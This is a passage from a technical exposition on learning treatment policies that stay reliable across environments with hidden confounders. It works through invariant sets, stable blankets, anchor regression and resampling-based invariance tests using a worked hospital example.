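A covariate that is not an invariant set on its own may still belong to a larger one. For example, X3 alone is not an invariant set if the environment shifts X2, but X2 and X3 together are. No invariant set contains X1, and Saengkyongam and colleagues call such a covariate strongly non-invariant. Formally, X1 is strongly non-invariant if, for every set S, an open path in Gˢ still connects the environment and the reward after we condition on both S and X1.

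They also describe how to find these covariates in the graph. The first step is to look for every covariate that the environment changes directly and that shares a hidden cause with the reward. These covariates lie on a path of the form

environment → covariate ← … ← U → … → reward,

where the dots stand for any number of further hidden variables, possibly none. The second step is to add all covariates that are descendants of those found in the first step. The covariates from both steps are the strongly non-invariant ones.

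Descendants of a collider are easy to overlook. Suppose a laboratory computes a risk score from X1 in the same way at every hospital, with some error, so that X4 := X1 + noise. The environment has no arrow into X4, but for patients with X4 = 1.5, the expected value of U is 0.5 at g = 1 and −0.5 at g = −1. This happens because X4 is a descendant of the collider X1, so conditioning on it opens the path from the environment to the reward. Like X4, X3 is correlated with the trait, does not affect the outcome, and is not directly changed by the environment. But X3 is safe because its link to the trait does not run through X1.

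The description is exact when an invariant set exists and every hidden variable has an arrow into the reward. The second condition fails if, for example, hospitals measure X3 on different machines, nobody records which machine each hospital uses, and the machine shifts the reading but has no effect on patients. The graph then contains the path environment → machine → X3 ← U → reward. Conditioning on X3 opens this path, so X3 is strongly non-invariant even though the environment has no direct arrow into it, and the two-step search would miss it. Treating the machine as part of how X3 arises would repair the graph by giving the environment a direct arrow into X3.

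### Graphs without an invariant set

A graph has no invariant set when the environment changes a hidden variable U that directly affects the reward. Only conditioning on U would block the path environment → U → reward, and a policy cannot use U because it is hidden. The heart-disease model applied to recent smokers has this problem if smoking affects the disease in ways that the recorded features do not capture.

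It also happens when a strongly non-invariant covariate is itself a cause of the reward. Suppose the laboratory value X1 is a sign of the trait and also affects how well the treatments work. Leaving X1 out of the policy leaves the path environment → X1 → reward open, while including it opens the path environment → X1 ← U → reward. Other covariates cannot block either path, because neither path contains one.

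So whether a covariate is safe to use depends on whether an open path connects the environment to the reward, not on whether the covariate causes the reward.

### Stable blankets in research on prediction

Work on prediction draws a similar distinction. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) defines the stable blanket of a target variable, a set of predictors that generalises across environments and, under mild conditions, has the smallest squared prediction error among such sets. The stable blanket is a subset of the Markov blanket, the smallest set of predictors that makes all the others unnecessary in a single environment.

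Xiang gives the graphical construction for the case without hidden variables. We first discard every effect of the target that the environment changes directly, along with its descendants. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining predictors that makes the other remaining ones superfluous. In one example graph, the Markov blanket contains six predictors and the stable blanket contains four of them.

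Covariates become unreliable for different reasons in prediction and in policy learning. In prediction, a predictor can be an effect of the target, such as a symptom of the disease the model has to detect. If the environment changes how the disease produces the symptom, the symptom becomes unreliable. In the bandit model, the covariates exist before the action and the reward, so none of them can be an effect of the reward. The unreliable ones instead share a hidden cause with it. The rule for descendants is the same in both settings, and Saengkyongam and colleagues note that the set of covariates that are not strongly non-invariant is related to the stable blanket.

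In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) study what is lost by predicting from causes alone. In their setting, someone publishes a prediction rule, and the people it concerns then change some of their covariates to suit their own goals. For example, a car insurer may predict claims from a car's safety features and colour. Extra safety features lower both the predicted and the actual risk, whereas choosing another colour lowers only the prediction. Using only direct causes prevents this kind of gaming, but also discards effects of the target that people cannot manipulate. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common types of goal these people might have, the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the direct causes.

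Hidden variables make the construction harder, because leaving them out of a stable blanket can destroy both its accuracy and its stability. Xiang shows that other observed predictors may have to replace them, including some with no direct link to the target. In the linear example, X3 stands in for the unrecorded trait. Xiang's main results assume that the environment does not directly change any variable connected to the target through hidden common causes. The linear example violates this assumption because the environment changes X1, but it still has an invariant set. Xiang also examines a weaker assumption, under which stable blankets may exist in such cases.

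### S-admissible sets and where the graph comes from

Invariant sets are even closer to an idea from transportability research. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal graph with extra nodes, called selection nodes, that point to every variable whose mechanism may differ between two populations. They then delete all arrows into the treatment. A set of covariates is S-admissible if the set and the treatment together d-separate the selection nodes from the outcome. (The S stands for the selection nodes, not for the set of covariates.)

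The definition of an invariant set keeps the arrows from the chosen covariates to the action, whereas the definition of S-admissibility deletes them. In the bandit graph, the chosen covariates block every path that those arrows create, so the two definitions select the same sets, with the environment in place of the selection nodes. Pearl and Bareinboim use admissible sets to compute the effect of a treatment in a particular new population. They average the effects measured for each value of the admissible covariates, weighting each value by its frequency in the new population. For a policy that must work in many unknown environments, these frequencies are unknown, so the aim is instead a rule that is good for each value of the covariates.

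One of their examples also shows how much depends on the graph. A trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each level of language proficiency, and the question is what the effect will be in New York. Proficiency influences neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it is related to age, which nobody measured and which changes the effect. Suppose that proficiency is distributed differently in New York. There are two possible explanations:

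- New Yorkers have the same ages but acquire language skills earlier. People with equal skills then differ in age between the cities, so the effect at each skill level differs as well. The average effect is the same in both cities, and one should ignore proficiency, just as a policy should ignore X1.
- New Yorkers have different ages, and skills depend on age in the same way in both cities. The environment then acts on a hidden cause of the outcome, so no set of recorded covariates is S-admissible.

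Pearl and Bareinboim note that the recorded variables are not enough to tell these explanations apart, although the explanations lead to different conclusions. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data, and they acknowledge that this knowledge is more demanding than what is needed to draw a graph for one population. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) instead takes a Bayesian approach to identifying admissible sets when the graph is unknown. Saengkyongam and colleagues use the graph only to define invariant sets and prove results about them, then test for invariance in data from several environments.

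## What is proved about invariant policies, and under which conditions

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove several results about how well a policy does in unobserved environments if it uses only an invariant set of covariates, identified from the graph. They show that such a policy never does worse than giving everyone the same treatment under weak assumptions, and that no policy has a better worst case under strong ones.

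All the results assume that we know the invariant sets and have enough data to compute expected rewards exactly. In that case, a single training environment is enough. We need several only to find the invariant sets when the graph is unknown.

### When pooling is already optimal

Let Q(x, a) be the expected reward if everyone with covariates x receives action a. Hidden variables can make Q differ between environments. But if the full set of covariates is invariant, Q is the same in every environment, and pooled learning gives a policy with the highest possible robust value. To prove this, let Vₑ(π) be the expected reward of policy π in environment e.

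1. Among patients with covariates x, a policy earns an average of Q(x, a) over the actions, weighted by π(a | x). An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the policy earns at most maxₐ Q(x, a).
2. Averaging over the patients in environment e gives Vₑ(π) ≤ Eₑ[maxₐ Q(X, a)].
3. A policy that picks the best action for each x reaches this bound. Since Q does not depend on e, the same policy reaches it in every environment, including the worst one.

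Pooled learning finds this policy because averaging Q over the training environments gives Q again.

In the linear example, this happens if g is 1 at every hospital and only the mean of X2 changes. The sum rule, which chooses action 0 when X1 + X2 is positive, is then the best policy at every hospital. At a hospital where the mean of X2 is 1, its reward is 0.803, compared with 0.583 for the rule that uses X2 alone. Leaving out X1 would lower the reward at every hospital without protecting against anything, so a hidden variable alone is not a reason to drop covariates.

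Step 3 requires that the policy can choose an action separately for each x. Suppose treatment 0 has a reward of 1 for young patients and 0 for old ones, treatment 1 has the opposite rewards, and a ward must give all its patients the same treatment. The better choice then depends on the share of old patients, even though Q is the same at every hospital.

With a finite sample, we only have an estimate of Q. If the estimate is within ε of the truth for every x and every action, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one, so the learned policy loses at most 2ε in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues use this argument to show that pooled learning approaches the optimum as the data grow. The estimate has to be accurate for every kind of patient, not only on average, because a new hospital may have many patients of a kind that was rare in training.

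### The best policy on one invariant set

Now suppose that only some set S of the covariates is invariant. Let Qˢ(x, a) be the expected reward of giving action a to everyone whose covariates in S have the values x. The Markov property implies that Qˢ is the same in every environment. We can then repeat the three steps with Qˢ in place of Q, comparing policies that use only the covariates in S. Among these policies, the one that is best in training is therefore best in every environment.

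This result holds in each environment separately, not only in the worst case. It also means that if the policy may use only X2, training on any mixture of hospitals leads to the same rule. When pooled learning used both X1 and X2, its rule changed with the share of patients from the hospital with g = −1.

The proof requires that every combination of covariate values can occur in every environment. If the training hospitals treated only adults, a policy could treat children in any way and still be optimal in training.

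Giving everyone action 0 requires no covariates, so it counts as a policy on S, whatever S is. The same is true of any other constant action or a coin toss. The best policy on S therefore does at least as well as any of these in every environment. The sum rule lacks this guarantee, since it does worse than a coin toss at g = −1.

The theorem does not compare an invariant policy with a hospital's current practice, though a hospital considering such a policy would want that comparison. Doctors at a hospital with g = 1 may already follow the sum rule, which has an expected reward of 0.691. If they do, switching to the invariant rule would lower the expected reward to 0.399.

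### Choosing among several invariant sets

There is often more than one invariant set. In the linear example with the second laboratory value X3, both {X2} and {X2, X3} are invariant. One way to choose a policy is to find the best one on each invariant set and keep the one with the highest average reward in training. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this policy has the highest robust value among all invariant policies if every hidden variable has a direct arrow into the reward.

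The proof defines L as the set of all covariates that are not strongly non-invariant. By definition, every invariant set lies inside L. The proof then uses the condition on hidden variables to show that L is itself invariant, which makes it the largest invariant set.

If a path from the environment to the reward passes through hidden variables, the first of them, U, has its own arrow into the reward. So there is also a direct path that follows the original up to U and then goes straight to the reward. L contains no hidden variables, so it can block the direct path only before U, where it also blocks the original path. We therefore only need to check the direct paths, such as environment → X1 ← U → reward. Here X1 is strongly non-invariant, so L contains neither X1 nor any of its descendants, and the collider at X1 blocks the path.

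The other half of the proof shows that the extra covariates in L cannot lower the reward. A policy that ignores a covariate has to choose one action for everyone who differs only in that covariate. The best single action for a group never gives a higher average reward than the best action for each member, because the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima (a case of Jensen's inequality).

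For example, a policy that uses X2 alone gives action 1 to all patients with X2 = −0.5, and their expected reward is 0.25. A policy that also uses X3 switches those with X3 above 0.5 to action 0, which raises the group's average expected reward to 0.599. The same reasoning doesn't justify adding X1, because it requires expected rewards to stay the same in every environment, and X1 breaks this requirement.

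The best policy on L is thus at least as good as every other invariant policy in every environment. Any invariant policy that performs best in training must match the best policy on L there, and by the result for a single invariant set, it must also match that policy in every other environment.

The condition on hidden variables and the existence of an invariant set together imply that no environment directly changes a hidden variable. Effect-invariance, a weaker property, covers some of the cases that this excludes.

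### Two invariant sets that cannot be combined

Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which there is no largest set L. It has four covariates and some hidden variables that affect only the covariates. Both {X1, X4} and {X2, X3} are invariant, but no set of three or more covariates is, and we cannot tell from the training data which pair will do better in other environments.

In a medical example, the covariates now represent the results of two tests. Two hidden traits, U3 and U4, determine which treatment works. The expected reward is U3 + U4 for action 0 and −(U3 + U4) for action 1.

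- X4 is the result of a test for U4, and X1 records whether the laboratory used a precise or a rough version of that test.
- X3 is the result of a test for U3, and X2 records which version of that test the laboratory used.

Each result equals the trait plus an error. The error in X4 is U1/2 with the precise version and 2U1 with the rough one, where U1 is a hidden factor such as how the sample was stored. The error in X3 depends on another hidden factor, U2, in the same way. All four hidden variables are independent and standard normal.

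So far, a policy can use all four covariates. But suppose U1 also influences which version of the other test the laboratory picks, and this influence differs between hospitals. X2 then contains information about the error in X4, but how to interpret it depends on the hospital. Any set with both X2 and X4 is therefore unstable. If U2 influences X1 in a similar way, any set with both X1 and X3 is unstable too. Every set of three covariates contains one of these two pairs.

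The best policy on {X1, X4} chooses action 0 when X4 is positive. By the formula from the linear example, its value is 0.714 among patients who had the precise test and 0.357 among those who had the rough one. The same holds for {X2, X3}, with X3 as the test result. The next table compares two hospitals.

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the precise test for U4 | 90% | 20% |
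| Patients with the precise test for U3 | 20% | 90% |
| Value of the best policy on {X1, X4} | 0.678 | 0.428 |
| Value of the best policy on {X2, X3} | 0.428 | 0.678 |

A learner trained at the first hospital would choose {X1, X4}, which does worse than {X2, X3} at the second hospital. More records from the first hospital would not help, since they contain no information about which tests other hospitals use. The floor still holds, as 0.428 is well above the 0 that giving everyone the same treatment yields.

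A hidden variable that affects one covariate and nothing else is harmless, because we can treat it as part of that covariate's noise. Hidden variables that affect several covariates but not the reward can cause problems, because they sometimes produce competing invariant sets. In a hospital, for example, one batch of chemicals or one poorly calibrated machine can distort several readings at once. Even with such variables, the result holds whenever a largest invariant set exists.

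### Comparison with every other policy

The results so far don't rule out that a policy that uses an unstable covariate could have a better worst case than any invariant policy. To rule this out, the class of environments must include some in which the unstable covariates are useless. Saengkyongam and colleagues call an environment confounding-removing if all strongly non-invariant covariates in it are independent of the hidden variables. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) uses a similar idea in earlier work on prediction.

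Their strongest theorem assumes that for each environment in the class, the class also contains a confounding-removing environment with the same distribution of covariates. It still requires that an invariant set exists and that every hidden variable directly affects the reward. Under these conditions, the invariant policy that is best in training, written π*, has the highest robust value of all policies.

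For the proof, let π be any policy, e any environment and e′ its confounding-removing counterpart.

1. In e′, the covariates outside L have no link to the hidden variables. They do not affect the reward directly either, since no invariant set would exist if one of them did. Once we know the covariates in L and the action, the others therefore provide no further information about the reward, and the expected reward is Qᴸ.
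2. It follows that π earns at most maxₐ Qᴸ for each patient in e′, however cleverly it uses the other covariates. On average, Vₑ′(π) ≤ Eₑ′[maxₐ Qᴸ].
3. The covariates have the same distribution in e and e′, so the right-hand side also equals Eₑ[maxₐ Qᴸ]. This is Vₑ(π*), the value of the best invariant policy in e.
4. For every environment e, the class thus contains an environment in which π earns no more than π* earns in e. The worst value of π therefore cannot exceed the worst value of π*.

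The proof does not claim that π does badly in e itself, where it may do much better than π*.

We can check the argument with the sum rule in the linear example. At g = 1, X1 has variance 2. In the counterpart, X1 is pure noise with the same variance, so the two hospitals' covariate records look identical. The covariance of X1 + X2 with X2/2 + U falls from 3/2 to 1/2, while the variance of X1 + X2 stays at 3. The sum rule's value is therefore √(2/π) × (1/2)/√3, or 0.230, compared with 0.399 for the invariant rule.

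The sum rule loses reward because X1 does not help identify the best action in this hospital, yet it sometimes overrides X2. For example, all patients with X2 = 1 should receive action 0, which has an expected reward of 0.5. The sum rule gives action 0 only to the 76% of them with X1 above −1, so the average reward for all patients with X2 = 1 drops to 0.260.

All the results assume that the reward function is fixed and that every covariate value can occur in every environment. Each result also has its own conditions.

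| Result | Further conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled learning has the highest robust value of all policies | The covariates taken all together form an invariant set |
| The best policy on S in training is the best policy on S everywhere | S is an invariant set |
| The best invariant policy in training does at least as well as any constant action everywhere | An invariant set exists |
| It has the highest robust value among invariant policies | An invariant set exists, and every hidden variable directly affects the reward |
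| It has the highest robust value among all policies | In addition, each environment has a confounding-removing counterpart with the same distribution of covariates |

### How much the strongest result needs

The condition about counterparts is demanding, and it fails in the linear example if only g varies. X1 then has variance g² + 1, and only g = 0 removes the confounding. The hospital with g = 0 is not a counterpart of the one with g = 1, because X1 has variance 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the condition holds if the class contains arbitrary interventions on the covariates that the environment affects. Some hospital could then have an X1 made of pure noise with variance 2.

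With X3 added, the condition as stated fails even with arbitrary interventions on X1. At g = 1, X1 and X3 are correlated because the trait raises both. In a hospital that removes the confounding, X1 is independent of the trait and therefore of X3, so no such hospital has the same joint distribution of covariates as at g = 1.

The proof works under a weaker condition. The covariates outside L no longer appear in the bound that step 3 carries over from e′ to e, so only the covariates in L need to have the same distribution in both environments. In the linear example, the distribution of X2 and X3 does not depend on g, so the hospital with g = 0 can be the counterpart of every other hospital. The theorem's conclusion then holds whenever the class includes that hospital. If the mean of X2 also varies, the class must include a hospital with g = 0 for each possible mean.

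Prediction requires a weaker condition. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) proves that the causal function, by which the covariates produce the outcome, has the smallest worst-case error if at least one intervention removes the confounding. In the paper's model, the outcome is the causal function plus noise that the interventions do not alter, so the causal function's error is the same in every environment. In an environment without confounding, no other function has a smaller error, so none can have a smaller worst-case error.

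A policy's value also depends on the mix of patients, so one such environment is not enough. Suppose the class consists of two hospitals, one with g = 0 and a mean X2 of 3, and the other with g = 1 and a mean X2 of 0.

| | g = 0, mean of X2 is 3 | g = 1, mean of X2 is 0 | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant rule | 1.500 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Sum rule | 1.479 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

At the first hospital, nearly everyone needs action 0, and both rules choose it for nearly everyone. X1 is uninformative there, but using it does little harm. Both rules do worst at the second hospital, where X1 is informative, so the sum rule has the better robust value. The theorem would apply if the class also contained a hospital with g = 0 and a mean X2 of 0.

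The invariant policy can also be optimal when no environment in the class removes the confounding. Suppose the class contains only two hospitals, with g = 1 and g = −1. The covariates have the same distribution at both, and the expected reward of action 0 is (X2 + X1)/2 at one and (X2 − X1)/2 at the other. If we average a policy's values at the two hospitals, the X1 terms cancel, leaving its value in a hospital where X1 is pure noise, which is at most 0.399. The policy's robust value is the lower of its two values and cannot exceed their average, so no policy has a robust value above 0.399. The invariant rule achieves this maximum. The sum rule's values at the two hospitals are 0.691 and −0.230, which average to 0.230, the same as its value in the counterpart.

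The stated conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the invariant policy can also be optimal when environments distort an unstable covariate in opposite directions, even if no environment makes that covariate useless.

### The cost of caution when shifts are bounded

The conclusion can fail if the shifts are limited and all in one direction. In the linear example, the sum rule has the better worst case if g stays above the break-even point of about 0.215.

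For most such classes, however, the sum rule is not the best robust policy. Suppose g can range from some minimum to 2. If the minimum is zero or more, the best robust policy is the one that is optimal at the minimum. No policy can do better at a hospital with that g, and this policy's value does not fall as g increases over the range. If the minimum is negative, the range includes g = 0, and the invariant rule is optimal. The table gives the worst-case values.

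| Lowest possible g | Invariant rule | Sum rule | Best robust policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.532 | 0.535 |
| 0.215 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.433 |
| 0.1 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.407 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.282 | 0.399 |
| −1 | 0.399 | −0.230 | 0.399 |

A policy that uses X1 can have a better worst case than the invariant rule whenever g is certain to stay above zero, but it gains almost nothing when g is near zero. The invariant rule falls at most 0.493 short of the best robust policy in this example, because even a doctor who could observe the trait would get a reward of only 0.892. *Causality and Generalizability* reports a related limit for prediction, where the causal function cannot be arbitrarily far from the best worst-case solution.

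In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) raise the same objection to predicting from causes alone. They argue that real changes are seldom arbitrarily large, and that exact invariance makes predictions worse when conditions are close to those in training. For policies, Saengkyongam and colleagues reply that we may not know how strongly future environments can change the system, and that the information in an unstable covariate may then be useless or harmful.

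The reply is convincing when nobody understands why the covariate is related to the hidden variable. Training data alone cannot supply the missing bound, because even if g lies between 0.5 and 2 in ten hospitals, an eleventh may give a supplement that makes g negative. Someone who knows how the trait affects the laboratory value may be able to rule this out, and could then reasonably use X1. So whether to insist on invariance depends partly on medical knowledge that is not part of the theorem.

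A policy can also give X1 some weight without trusting it fully. If the lowest g is assumed to be 0.1, the best policy gives X1 a weight of about 0.1 and X2 a weight of 0.5. If that bound is wrong and a hospital has g = −1, this policy still earns 0.232, whereas the sum rule earns −0.230. At g = 1 it earns 0.536, more than the invariant rule but less than the sum rule.

### Anchor regression as a middle course for prediction

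Rothenhäusler and colleagues turn this kind of compromise into a method for predicting an outcome from covariates. Their anchor is a variable from outside the system that accounts for differences between groups of data, such as the hospital label. For each candidate formula, they split the prediction error into the part that the anchor explains and the rest. With hospital labels, the explained part is the average error at each hospital. The method then minimises

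(mean square of the rest) + γ · (mean square of the explained part).

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, the method puts more weight on making the average error zero at every hospital. In the limit, it gives the two-stage least squares estimate, which recovers the causal effect if the anchor influences the outcome only through the covariates and is unrelated to the hidden variables. For values of γ in between, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the formula minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to a strength set by γ.

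A small invented example shows why. A hidden variable U with mean 0 and variance 1 affects both a measurement X := s + U and an outcome Y := X + U. The shift s is +1 at one training hospital and −1 at the other, and the two contribute equal amounts of data. If we predict Y by bX, the error is (1 − b)s + (2 − b)U. The average error at a hospital is (1 − b)s, and the rest is (2 − b)U, so the method minimises

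(2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)².

This is also the mean squared error at a hospital where s² equals γ, so minimising it gives the lowest worst-case error over all hospitals with s² up to γ. The solution is b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ), which is 1.5 for pooling and approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows. The table shows the mean squared errors (lower is better).

| Method | b | s = 0 | s = ±1 (training) | s = ±2 | s = ±5 |
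| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling (γ = 1) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 4) | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Causal effect (γ without limit) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 4, the method has the smallest worst-case error for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. It is less accurate than pooling at the training hospitals and less accurate than the causal formula at s = ±5. The user has to choose γ, which requires judging how large future shifts may be. But a misjudgement leads to less error than it would with pooling, whose error grows much faster with the shift.

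Anchor regression would not solve the problem in the linear bandit example. It protects against shifts in the averages of variables, but a change in g leaves every average at zero and alters only how X1 varies with the trait. If we assigned treatments by coin toss and fitted a separate reward formula for each, the average error at every hospital would be zero whatever weight we gave X1. The extra penalty would then have no effect, and the method would return the pooled formula for every γ.

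The theorems for policies treat a set of covariates as either invariant or not. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest future work that extends trade-offs allowing partial invariance to bandits. They also propose transferring invariant information to a new environment to reduce how much a learner must explore there.

*Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) develops this second idea for linear bandits whose reward model changes while they are in use. It measures regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. With enough past data, the regret of its algorithm depends on how many dimensions of the reward model change, not on how many it has in total. In the linear example, a hospital that already knew the weight of X2 would only have to relearn the weight of X1. It could then benefit from X1 without assuming a bound on g, but only if outcomes arrive soon enough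 to learn from. Some patients would receive the wrong treatment while the hospital was learning.

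## Finding an invariant set in recorded data

If we don't know the causal graph, we have to find invariant sets with a statistical test. The algorithm of Saengkyongam and colleagues checks each possible set of covariates and keeps those for which the reward seems to behave the same way in all training environments. It then learns a policy from one of these sets.

### Two assumptions that link the data to the graph

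By the Markov property, d-separation in the graph implies stability in the data. A test relies on the reverse inference, from stability to d-separation, which requires two assumptions.

Faithfulness is the assumption that stability is never a coincidence: if the distribution of the reward given S is the same in every environment under some policy that uses only S, then S d-separates the environment from the reward. In the linear example, this assumption would fail if every hospital that raises the mean of X2 also lowered the mean of the trait U by half as much. The sum X2/2 + U would then keep its distribution, and each treatment would have the same distribution of rewards at every hospital, although the graph has open paths through both X2 and U. Such exact cancellations have probability zero in a linear model whose coefficients come from a continuous distribution. But near-cancellations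 are possible, and a finite sample cannot distinguish them from exact ones. Cancellation is also more likely where someone adjusts one factor to offset another.

The other assumption is that the training environments vary enough that any invariance holding in all of them also holds in every other environment. Suppose the training hospitals all have g = 1 and differ only in the mean of X2. The set {X1, X2} then passes any invariance test, however many records there are, but a policy that relies on it does harm at a hospital with g = −1. The case for this assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how hospitals differ.

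Together, the assumptions mean that we need to test only one policy for each set S. If the reward given S is stable under one policy on S, faithfulness implies d-separation, and the Markov property then implies stability under every other policy on S. Saengkyongam and colleagues call this one policy the test policy. In theory any policy on S will work, but with real data some make instability much easier to detect than others.

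### Why the records can mislead

Suppose software chooses the treatments at two hospitals, one with g = 1 and one with g = −1. It gives each patient the treatment favoured by the sum rule (action 0 when X1 + X2 is positive) with probability 0.8, and the other treatment with probability 0.2. This is the logging policy, and it uses X1.

The set {X2} is invariant, but a direct test on these records would reject it. Among patients with X2 = 0, the average recorded reward is 0.339 at the first hospital and −0.339 at the second. This difference arises through the path environment → X1 → action → reward, as with the sum rule earlier, so more records would make the rejection more certain.

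We therefore need to know how rewards would have varied with X2 if a policy that used only X2 had chosen the treatments. The records contain this information because the software had some chance of choosing each treatment for every patient.

### Testing one candidate set

*Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) presents a general way to test a hypothesis about one distribution with data from another. The method applies to a candidate set S as follows.

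1. Choose a test policy that uses only the covariates in S.
2. Give each record a weight, the probability of its action under the test policy divided by the probability under the logging policy.
3. In each environment, draw a smaller set of records, favouring those with high weights. This resample imitates data that the test policy would have produced.
4. Merge the resamples and fit a regression that predicts the reward from the covariates in S.
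5. Compute the residuals (actual minus predicted rewards), split them by environment again, and test whether they have the same distribution in each one. Keep S unless the test rejects, for example at the 5% level.

The next table shows the weights of three records for two possible test policies, one that always chooses action 0 and one that tosses a coin.

| Record | X1 | X2 | Action | Logging probability | Weight if always action 0 | Weight if coin toss |
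| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0/0.8 = 0 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 |

Record 2 gets a high weight because the software rarely gave action 0 to patients like this one. It gave action 0 to only 20% of patients with a negative X1 + X2, compared with 80% of the others, so recipients in the two groups get weights of 5 and 1.25. Since 0.2 × 5 and 0.8 × 1.25 both equal 1, the weighted recipients of action 0 have the same mix of covariates as all patients.

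The resample never contains the same record twice, and the chance of drawing a particular group of records is proportional to the product of their weights. If we draw two of the three records for the coin-toss policy, the products are 1.5625 for records 1 and 2, 0.390625 for records 1 and 3, and 1.5625 for records 2 and 3. The probabilities are therefore 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. Thams and colleagues avoid duplicates because some tests work poorly with them. An extreme example is a test for whether a quantity ever takes exactly the same value twice.

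Resampling produces an ordinary data set that any test can use. One can estimate an average reward by using the weights directly, without resampling, but many tests, such as those that rank all the observations, do not reduce to an average over single records.

The procedure now gives the right answer for {X2}. If everyone receives action 0, the reward is X2/2 + U plus noise. The regression on X2 finds the slope 1/2, and the residuals are U plus noise, with mean 0 and variance 2 at both hospitals.

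### How many records to draw

Thams and colleagues prove that, with growing data, the procedure rejects as often as the same test would on data that the test policy had really produced. This holds for true and false hypotheses alike, so the procedure inherits both the error rate and the power of the test. The proof has two conditions:

- The average squared weight is finite. A logging policy that gives every action at least some fixed minimum probability satisfies this.
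- The size of the resample grows without limit, but more slowly than the square root of the number of records.

The second condition is strict, since the square root of 10,000 is only 100. Large resamples fail because one group can have too few records. Suppose we have 10,000 records from one hospital, and the test policy always chooses action 0. About 4,000 patients with a positive X1 + X2 and about 1,000 with a negative X1 + X2 received action 0. The resample should contain equal numbers of both groups. A resample of 100 can easily do this, but one of 3,000 would need 1,500 records from the group of 1,000, so it has to take too many from the other group.

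Thams and colleagues also show that no resampling scheme works without the condition in general. For any scheme whose resample size grows as a power of the number of records greater than one half, they construct a case in which the average squared weight is finite and the hypothesis is true, but the test almost always rejects it once there are enough records. Most cases are less extreme. In a simulation with 10,000 records, their test kept its 5% error rate at resample sizes moderately above 100, the square root of the number of records, and lost it only at larger sizes.

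They also give a bound for finite samples, but it is often too loose to be useful. For one hospital in the linear example, with 10,000 records and a test policy that always chooses action 0, the average squared weight is 3.125. With a resample of only 20 records, the bound for a nominal 5% test is about 32%. In practice, they suggest increasing the resample size as long as the actions in the resample still follow the test policy, which one can check with another test. This check does not work for a policy that always chooses action 0, because every record in its resample has that action. In that case, comparing the covariates of the resample with those of all patients would be more informative.

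When the weights have a known upper limit, Thams and colleagues offer a simpler method without the square-root restriction. It keeps each record with a probability equal to its weight divided by the limit. In the example the limit is 5, so the method always keeps record 2, keeps record 1 with probability 1/4, and never keeps record 3. About 2,000 of the 10,000 records remain, and they are an exact sample from the test policy. The method can discard nearly all the data when some actions were very rare. If the smallest logging probability were 0.001, the limit could be as high as 1,000, which would leave only about 10 records.

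If nobody recorded the logging probabilities, one can estimate them from one part of the data and run the test on the other. The guarantee then also requires that the estimated weights approach the true ones quickly enough and that the resample be small compared with the part used for estimation.

Records from software have known probabilities, but they can violate another assumption, that each record is independent of the others. Many bandit programs learn while they run, so the action for one patient depends on the outcomes of earlier patients. In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, Guo and Xu (2025) show that widely used programs may never converge to a stable policy if their model of the reward is wrong, which can invalidate later statistical analysis. One of their examples is LinUCB, which assumes that the reward is a linear function of the covariates. They list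 unobserved features among the causes of a wrong model, and hidden variables are also the reason invariance is relevant. They prove that their weighted estimator gives valid confidence intervals when the policy converges, but they do not study invariance tests.

### What the residual test cannot detect

The test in step 5 should reject {X1, X2}, because the meaning of X1 changes between hospitals. Whether it does depends on the test policy and on which feature of the residuals the test compares. In their experiments, Saengkyongam and colleagues use the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the residuals and checks whether those from some environment tend to be higher than the rest, so it mainly detects differences in averages.

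Suppose the test policy always chooses action 0. The regression predicts X2/2 + bX1 for some weight b, so the residual is U − bX1 plus noise. U and X1 have mean zero at every hospital, so the residual does too, whatever the values of g and b. A test of averages therefore has no power against {X1, X2}, even with unlimited data. A policy that always chooses action 1 has the same problem. A more flexible regression would not help, because positive and negative values of X1 would still cancel in the average.

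A test policy that depends on X1 can break this balance. If it chooses action 0 when X1 is positive and action 1 otherwise, patients with a high trait get the right treatment at a hospital with g = 1 and the wrong one at a hospital with g = −1. The average residual is then 0.564 at the first hospital and −0.564 at the second. About 20 resampled records from each hospital would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

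This does not work for the hospitals with g = 1/2 and g = 2. Both give X1 a weight of 0.4, so a test of averages has no power against {X1, X2} under any policy. The following table compares the two pairs of hospitals, assuming the regression can represent the correct shape.

| Hospitals | Test policy | Average residuals | Variances of residuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g = 1 and g = −1 | always action 0 | 0 and 0 | 2.00 and 2.00 |
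| g = 1 and g = −1 | action 0 if X1 is positive | 0.564 and −0.564 | 1.68 and 1.68 |
| g = 1/2 and g = 2 | always action 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.80 and 1.20 |
| g = 1/2 and g = 2 | action 0 if X1 is positive | 0 and 0 | 1.80 and 1.20 |

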